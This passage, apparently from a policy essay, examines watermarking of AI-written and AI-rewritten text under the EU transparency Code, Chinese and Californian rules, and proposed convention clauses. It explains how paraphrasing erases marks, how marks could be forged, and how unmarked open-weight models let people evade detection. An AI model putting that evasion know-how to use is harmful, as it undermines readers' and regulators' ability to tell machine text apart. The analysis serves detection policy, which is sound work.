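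A verifier also can't tighten the thresholds if it receives only yes-or-no answers from providers that each use a 1% false-positive rate. The providers would have to adopt a stricter rate themselves or send the verifier their p-values. With p-values from ten keys, the verifier could report a mark whenever the smallest is below 0.001, and show the public only the verdict. Keeping the p-values private is an advantage of using a trusted verifier, because publishing them would help forgers.

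### A shared "some AI wrote this" signal

Most readers care more about whether a model wrote a text than about which model did. If all providers used a common mark, the editor would need only one test at the 1% level, and would find 80% of 200-token texts instead of 53%.

A common mark would also help detect text that a second model has lightly edited. If A's mark has faded to a z-score of 2 and B's new mark also reaches only 2, ten separate detectors, each with a threshold of 3.09, would find neither. With one shared key, the two marks would combine for a z-score of 4, well above the 2.33 needed for a single test.

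Even with a shared key, providers have reasons to want their own marks, such as keeping their models' output out of new training data. If a sampler applies a shared key and a private one together, the two split the signal. With an equal split, the typical score for each falls from 3.17 to 3.17/√2, or 2.24, and testing for the shared key alone detects about 47% of 200-token texts, which is worse than testing for ten separate marks. On this approximation, the shared key does better only when it replaces more than about 17 separate keys, or about 40 for 400-token texts.

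A shared mark would also change who is harmed by forgery. A forged Claude mark could make Anthropic look responsible for a defamatory article, whereas a forged shared mark wouldn't implicate any particular company. It could still make a person's own writing look machine-made, and the key would be more likely to leak if many organisations held it. Fairoze and colleagues warn that if everyone has a secret key, an attacker can mark large amounts of human text until nobody trusts the detector.

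It seems better for providers to keep separate keys and share only the result of detection. A verifier could test for each provider's mark and tell the public only that a participating provider's model probably wrote or reworded part of the text. This loses the statistical gain of a single test, but it limits the damage if a key leaks and lets providers use different schemes. Leaving the provider unnamed also makes sense because a mark doesn't show whose model wrote the original. The editor's paragraph, for example, carries B's mark although A's model wrote the story.

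A court or regulator may still need the provider's name, which the verifier could disclose on request, together with the p-value and the result of any tampering test. B could then search any records it keeps for the request that produced the paraphrase. If B still has the user's prompt, that prompt will contain A's original paragraph.

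## Writing a shared rule and dealing with models outside it

A verifier can check only for marks that providers have agreed to apply and let others detect. The closest thing to such an agreement is the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drew up for the EU and which came out on 10 June 2026. Its first part turns providers' general duty under Article 50(2) of the AI Act into specific measures. Signatories must follow the measures worded with "will", but those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional, including several that matter most for rewriting.

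### What the Code requires for plain text

Under the Code, most kinds of content need both a signed record in the file's metadata and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text inside a Word, PDF or HTML file counts as "containerised" and needs both.

Signatories must mark plain text longer than 200 tokens. Shorter text counts as "very short text", which current methods often can't mark reliably, though the drafters expect the limit to fall. If B's model paraphrases a whole article in one go, the result must carry a mark, but an app that rewrites the article one sentence at a time need not mark anything, even though its user ends up with much the same text. Leaving the mark on at every length would take almost no extra computation during sampling, and the evidence would add up once the user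 put the sentences back together.

The Code encourages companies that develop models to build in marking "at the model level", so that firms building products on those models get it ready-made. The term covers any mark that enters the text during generation, including one added by the sampler, so the mark doesn't have to be trained into the weights. A firm that builds an app on B's model may rely on B's mark, but it is still responsible if the app's text is unmarked. The Code only encourages this measure, so it seems to allow companies to leave API marking off by default, as OpenAI and Mistral do.

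Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. Normally anyone who might see the content should have access, but the Code lets providers restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until better methods exist. The detector must delete submissions as soon as it has checked them. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still finds the old marks, and one that goes out of business must hand its detector to the authorities. Both rules are useful because a text can outlast the model that wrote it.

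By the next deadline, 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can adopt a standard method for passing a text to the right detectors, run a shared detector, put a "signpost" in the content (a publicly readable signal that shows which detector to use), or propose something comparable. A signpost is a poor fit for plain text because it would have to be a second mark in the same words. By the earlier calculation, two marks that split the signal equally would each be detectable in about 47% of 200-token texts, compared with 80% for a single mark. The Code also rules out any solution that makes other marks less robust. Passing texts between detectors, or sharing one, looks more practical.

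The Code is loosest on testing. Signatories must test their marks before release and regularly afterwards, on texts of different lengths and kinds. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, each provider may use its own. Providers don't have to involve outside experts. The Code lists paraphrasing and "translation cycles" among the ordinary changes that a mark should withstand, as far as technically feasible. That qualification removes most of the duty for plain text, since almost none of the marks in Meta's tests survived a paraphrase by a model.

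### Whether B must keep A's mark

Measure 1.2, "Non-removal of markings", doesn't stop B's model from destroying A's mark. Signatories promise their best efforts to preserve existing "metadata markings" on content that users give to their systems, where this is feasible and open standards make the markings recognisable. Their terms of use will also forbid customers to remove these markings.

Under the Code, a text watermark isn't a metadata marking. The glossary defines a watermark as part of the content and "not auxiliary metadata". The measure on marking also states that plain text can't carry metadata. The narrow wording was probably deliberate, because a later paragraph of the same measure uses the broader phrase "machine-readable markings". It is also reasonable, because B can't recognise A's mark without A's key.

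The result depends on how the user submits the text. Suppose the bridge paragraph is in a Word file with a signed record from provider A. If the user uploads the file to B's service and gets a Word file back, B should carry A's record forward, or replace it if it would no longer be accurate. If the user pastes the same paragraph into a chat window, there is no record to keep, and B may let A's text mark disappear.

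B still has to mark its own output, because the Code covers text that a model has "manipulated" as well as text it has generated. When B paraphrases marked text, the Code allows the old mark to disappear but requires a new one. This is close to the "always mark" rule, although none of the Code's measures is worded that way. The exemption for translation still applies.

Signatories may not sell or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" machine-readable markings, a broader phrase that includes text marks. The ban would cover a service advertised as a way to make AI text undetectable, but not an ordinary paraphraser, even though the paraphraser does the same damage to A's mark. The ban also applies only to what signatories offer. They must forbid their customers to tamper with metadata, but they need not forbid anyone to use their models to remove a text mark.

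### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 signed the part for providers and 219 signed the part for deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work), so 56 signed both. About half of the July signatories were small or recent companies.

The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Apple, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Grammarly, QuillBot and DeepL are also missing, which may matter as much for rewriting because people use those services to correct, paraphrase or translate text. Grammarly and DeepL have less reason to sign because grammar correction and translation are mostly exempt, but paraphrasing often isn't exempt.

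The list of signatories is only a rough guide to which texts carry marks. Claude's text carries a mark when it comes from Amazon's cloud, although Amazon hasn't signed. Meta has signed, but it isn't clear that any Meta product marks its text. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) introduces the decision by discussing photorealistic media and a tool for recognising images.

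A company that doesn't sign the Code must comply with the same law by other means. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that non-signatories may have to compare their own measures with the Code's and should expect more requests for information. National market surveillance authorities will assess them individually, whereas signatories can rely on the Code, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have found adequate. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, calls the benefit of following an approved code a presumption of compliance, but the Code itself provides that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories must accept the entire section for providers, though they can withdraw later.

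The AI Act sets fines for breaking Article 50, but refusing to sign the Code doesn't break it. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the transparency duties in force. The transition period for older generative systems has now ended. Content that was already available before 2 August still needs no mark, but if someone asks a model to paraphrase an unmarked AI article from 2025, the paraphrase is new output and needs one.

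The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September 2026 to share good practice and improve the methods. They are the obvious place to negotiate what the Code leaves out.

### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, rely mainly on visible labels. For text, a provider must put a notice at the beginning, the end or another suitable place, or next to the text in the chat window. It must also put a label in the metadata of files. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, so a person who copies only the body of an answer from a chat window may leave both labels behind. The measures go further than the Code in one respect, because they forbid everyone, not just signatories, to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so. Users can ask for output without the visible notice, but the provider must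 then make them responsible for labelling it and keep a log for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio that their systems create, but it doesn't cover text. A text convention could still borrow its rule on licensing. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled it.

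A provider could therefore satisfy both sets of rules without putting a pattern in the words of its text. Of the three sets, only the EU's requires a provider to mark plain text in a way that remains when someone copies the words.

### Clauses for rewriting

The Code was written for all kinds of AI content, and a convention for rewritten text would need more detail. The table gives draft wording for eight clauses.

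| Subject | What the Code provides | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | A duty to mark generated or manipulated text, with the Act's exemptions | A signatory will mark the output whenever its model paraphrases, summarises or translates a text, whoever or whatever wrote the source. |
| Requests for unmarked text | Nothing | No instruction in a prompt or a source text will switch the mark off. |
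| Old marks | A duty to keep metadata only | Rewriting may destroy an old text mark if the signatory applies its own mark to the result. No signatory will imitate another's mark. |
| Business customers | Encouragement to make marking easy for them | Marking will be on by default. A customer that switches it off must agree not to offer rewriting to others without a mark of its own. |
| Wording of results | A clear result that gives the type of marking | A positive result will state that a model wrote or reworded part of the text. A negative result will list the providers checked and state that the text may still come from a model. |
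| Published tests | Internal tests with no set figures | Every year, and after each change of model or marking method, a signatory will publish its detection rates for paraphrases, summaries and translations of 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens. It will also publish how often its detector flags human text before and after a grammar-only edit. |
| Keys and windows | Nothing | Each signatory will use its own random keys, a window of three or four tokens, and a scheme that preserves the probabilities of whole texts on average. |
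| Open-weight models | A notice in the documentation about keeping metadata | A signatory that releases weights will release a marking sampler with them and switch it on in the default settings. |

The first clause is likely to meet the most resistance because it removes the exemption for translation. Anthropic already marks translations, so the clause is workable, but a translation company could fairly object that its customers wrote the originals. The clause on results partly addresses that objection. If providers won't accept both clauses, it would be better to leave translations unmarked than to mark them and let detectors report them as machine-written.

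The clause on old marks does not require preserving them. Once detectors can exchange queries, B's service could instead send each source text to the other providers, ask whether it carries a mark, and pass on the answer. But B would then be sending its users' private documents to competitors, and a zero-bit mark like the published SynthID-Text has no room to record the answer. Requiring a new mark is simpler and needs nothing from A.

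The technical clause's figure of three or four tokens is a compromise between resistance to editing and resistance to copying by other models. Researchers may find a better number, so the figure belongs in an annex that the task forces can change without renegotiating everything else.

Providers will probably resist publishing their test results, because a low detection rate looks bad even when the task makes a higher rate impossible. But without those results, a school or a newspaper can't tell whether a missing mark means anything.

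### Models outside the rule

Some rewriting will always happen on models whose operators haven't agreed to a shared rule. These operators may be services that haven't signed, companies that host open-weight models, or people who run such a model on their own computers.

The law covers more of this group than the Code does. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), free and open-source systems are exempt from most of the AI Act but not from Article 50. A file of weights, however, is a model rather than a system. The law firm William Fry notes that the duty to mark applies to the system built with the model, while developers of the underlying models are only encouraged to help. According to the European Commission, a company that retrains someone else's system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider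 of a new system. Ordinary fine-tuning usually removes a mark from the weights, so the company then has to make sure that its service marks text in some other way.

The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their output there, but the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use shouldn't be enough by itself. A paraphrasing site that serves only American customers could therefore fall outside the law even if one of its texts reaches an editor in Paris.

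Hosting companies, which run open models for others, are the hardest group to organise. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, tried to count them but could not get a clear number. Two well-known lists shared only about half their entries, and Hof thinks the total is probably in the hundreds. Each host runs its own sampler, so a promise by the model's developer doesn't bind any of them.

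Even if they all cooperated, their separate keys would make detection harder. Hof gives the example of a hundred companies that host the same DeepSeek model, each with its own key. By the earlier calculations, a verifier that tests all hundred keys with a total false positive rate of 1% would detect about 29% of freshly written 200-token texts. If rewriting halves the evidence, it would detect only about 2% of close rewrites of that length.

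A specialist marking company could run the keyed step for many small hosts, using a single key. The Code allows signatories to rely on outside suppliers like this, and the suppliers can sign it too. A leaked key would affect every host that used the supplier, but ten suppliers with ten keys would be far easier to check and guard than a hundred hosts.

Marking by default in widely used software would also help. If vLLM, for example, marked output unless the host turned marking off, hosts that hadn't thought about it would start marking. Each host would still need its own secret key, because a default key in public code would let anyone forge the mark. Online marketplaces that resell access to many hosts could require all of them to mark, as California's licensing rule does for images.

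None of this constrains a person running a downloaded model on a laptop. The Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who assembles a system at home might still have duties, but no authority would be able to check whether they met them.

### How much rewriting a convention would catch

The share of model-rewritten texts that a detector would find is roughly

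coverage = s × m × d,

where s is the share of rewriting done by cooperating services, m is the share of those services' output that carries a mark, and d is the detection rate for marked rewrites. With s = 0.8, m = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58.

These three inputs are guesses. Nobody has published how much rewriting each service does, and s could be well below 0.8 because the specialist rewriting tools are absent from the Code. m is lower if API customers leave marking off. The earlier rates for textGrain provide a check on the third input. The next table assumes that close rewriting halves the evidence, leaves s and m unchanged, and uses the square-root rule to extend the 400-token rate to 1,000 tokens. In the ten-key columns, the total false positive rate is held at 1%.

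| Length of rewrite | Detection, one key | Coverage, one key | Detection, ten keys | Coverage, ten keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 23% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| 400 tokens | 37% | 27% | 14% | 10% |
| 1,000 tokens | 79% | 57% | 52% | 37% |

So 0.58 is about right for a close rewrite of 1,000 tokens when the reader already knows which provider to check. With ten keys to test, the rewrite would need about 1,600 tokens for the same figure to hold. For short texts, recruiting more signatories makes little difference. At 200 tokens with one key, raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about two percentage points to coverage, while raising the detection rate by ten points adds seven.

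A regulator could also measure coverage directly by requesting about 385 rewrites from different services, in proportion to how much people use each one, and counting how many a verifier flags. This would measure coverage to within five percentage points without relying on the formula's assumption that the three factors are unrelated.

The formula describes casual users, who choose a service for its price or quality, or because it came with their phone. They don't consider whether it marks text, so the average over all services is a fair guide to what happens to their texts. Someone who wants to pass off machine-written text as human will look for a service that doesn't mark. For that person, s and the coverage are both zero, however many other services cooperate. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 makes a real difference to casual users but hardly any to someone who needs only one good unmarked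 model. Open-weight models make it very likely that such a model will always be available.

For example, a newspaper might receive 1,000 freelance articles, 300 of which were rewritten by a model. The writers of 30 of those deliberately chose a service that doesn't watermark its output. With coverage of 0.58 for the other 270 and a total false positive rate of 1%, the detector finds about 156 of the rewritten articles and wrongly flags 7 of the 700 that no model touched. It misses the 30 unmarked articles, except perhaps one that it flags by chance.

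Of the 163 flagged articles, 96% had passed through a model. So had about 144 of the 837 articles that the detector didn't flag, or 17%. Before the check, the editor would have put the chance at 30% for any article, so a missing mark lowers her estimate to 17%, which is not nearly enough to certify an article as human. Hof likewise says that people can use a mark they find even if many providers stay out, but what they can conclude from a missing one depends on how many take part.

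### Whether it is worth the cost

The case for a convention starts with the fact that marking takes almost no computing time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that experts reject claims that it makes AI writing worse. Most use is probably casual, and much of the harm from unlabelled text involves no plan to deceive. A freelancer who has a chatbot tidy up an article may not think to mention it, and a company collecting training data may take in machine-written text without noticing. In both cases, a mark that appears half the time is much better than none. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass.

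Critics reply that the burden falls on the wrong people. The title of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the mark to a badge of shame. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's mark applies even to text that the model only proofread, while a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label. The publisher's exemption concerns a separate duty to label AI text for readers. Under Article 50(4), that duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility, though the hidden mark may still be there. The contrast is still uncomfortable, because someone who used a model to fix their grammar can face an accusation that a publisher with an editor avoids.

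A post from CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, adds that marks of this kind both include too much and miss too much. It also says that a provider could respond to a user who deliberately defeats its mark by suspending the account or suing for breach of contract, but that people who lose one subscription can usually take out another under a different name.

Marking may also change how a model behaves and make it less secure, according to research reported by Hale (2026) in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*. Even if a scheme preserves the model's probabilities on average, the model might refuse a dangerous request more or less reliably under a particular key than it did in unmarked tests. Providers can deal with this by running their safety tests with the mark switched on and repeating them when they change keys. This adds some work that the timing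 figures don't include, but it is a modest addition to tests they have to run anyway.

The greater harm depends on how people use the results. If the newspaper treats a mark as a reason to ask the writer a question, the seven innocent freelancers have to answer an awkward email. If it stops commissioning anyone whose work is flagged, those seven lose their income, and so do writers who only had their own work translated, while the 30 who set out to deceive keep theirs. Coverage of 58% seems well worth the small expense of marking if a mark only prompts a question. If a mark ends a writer's commissions, even much higher coverage wouldn't be enough, because nearly all of the extra texts it caught would come from people who weren't hiding anything.
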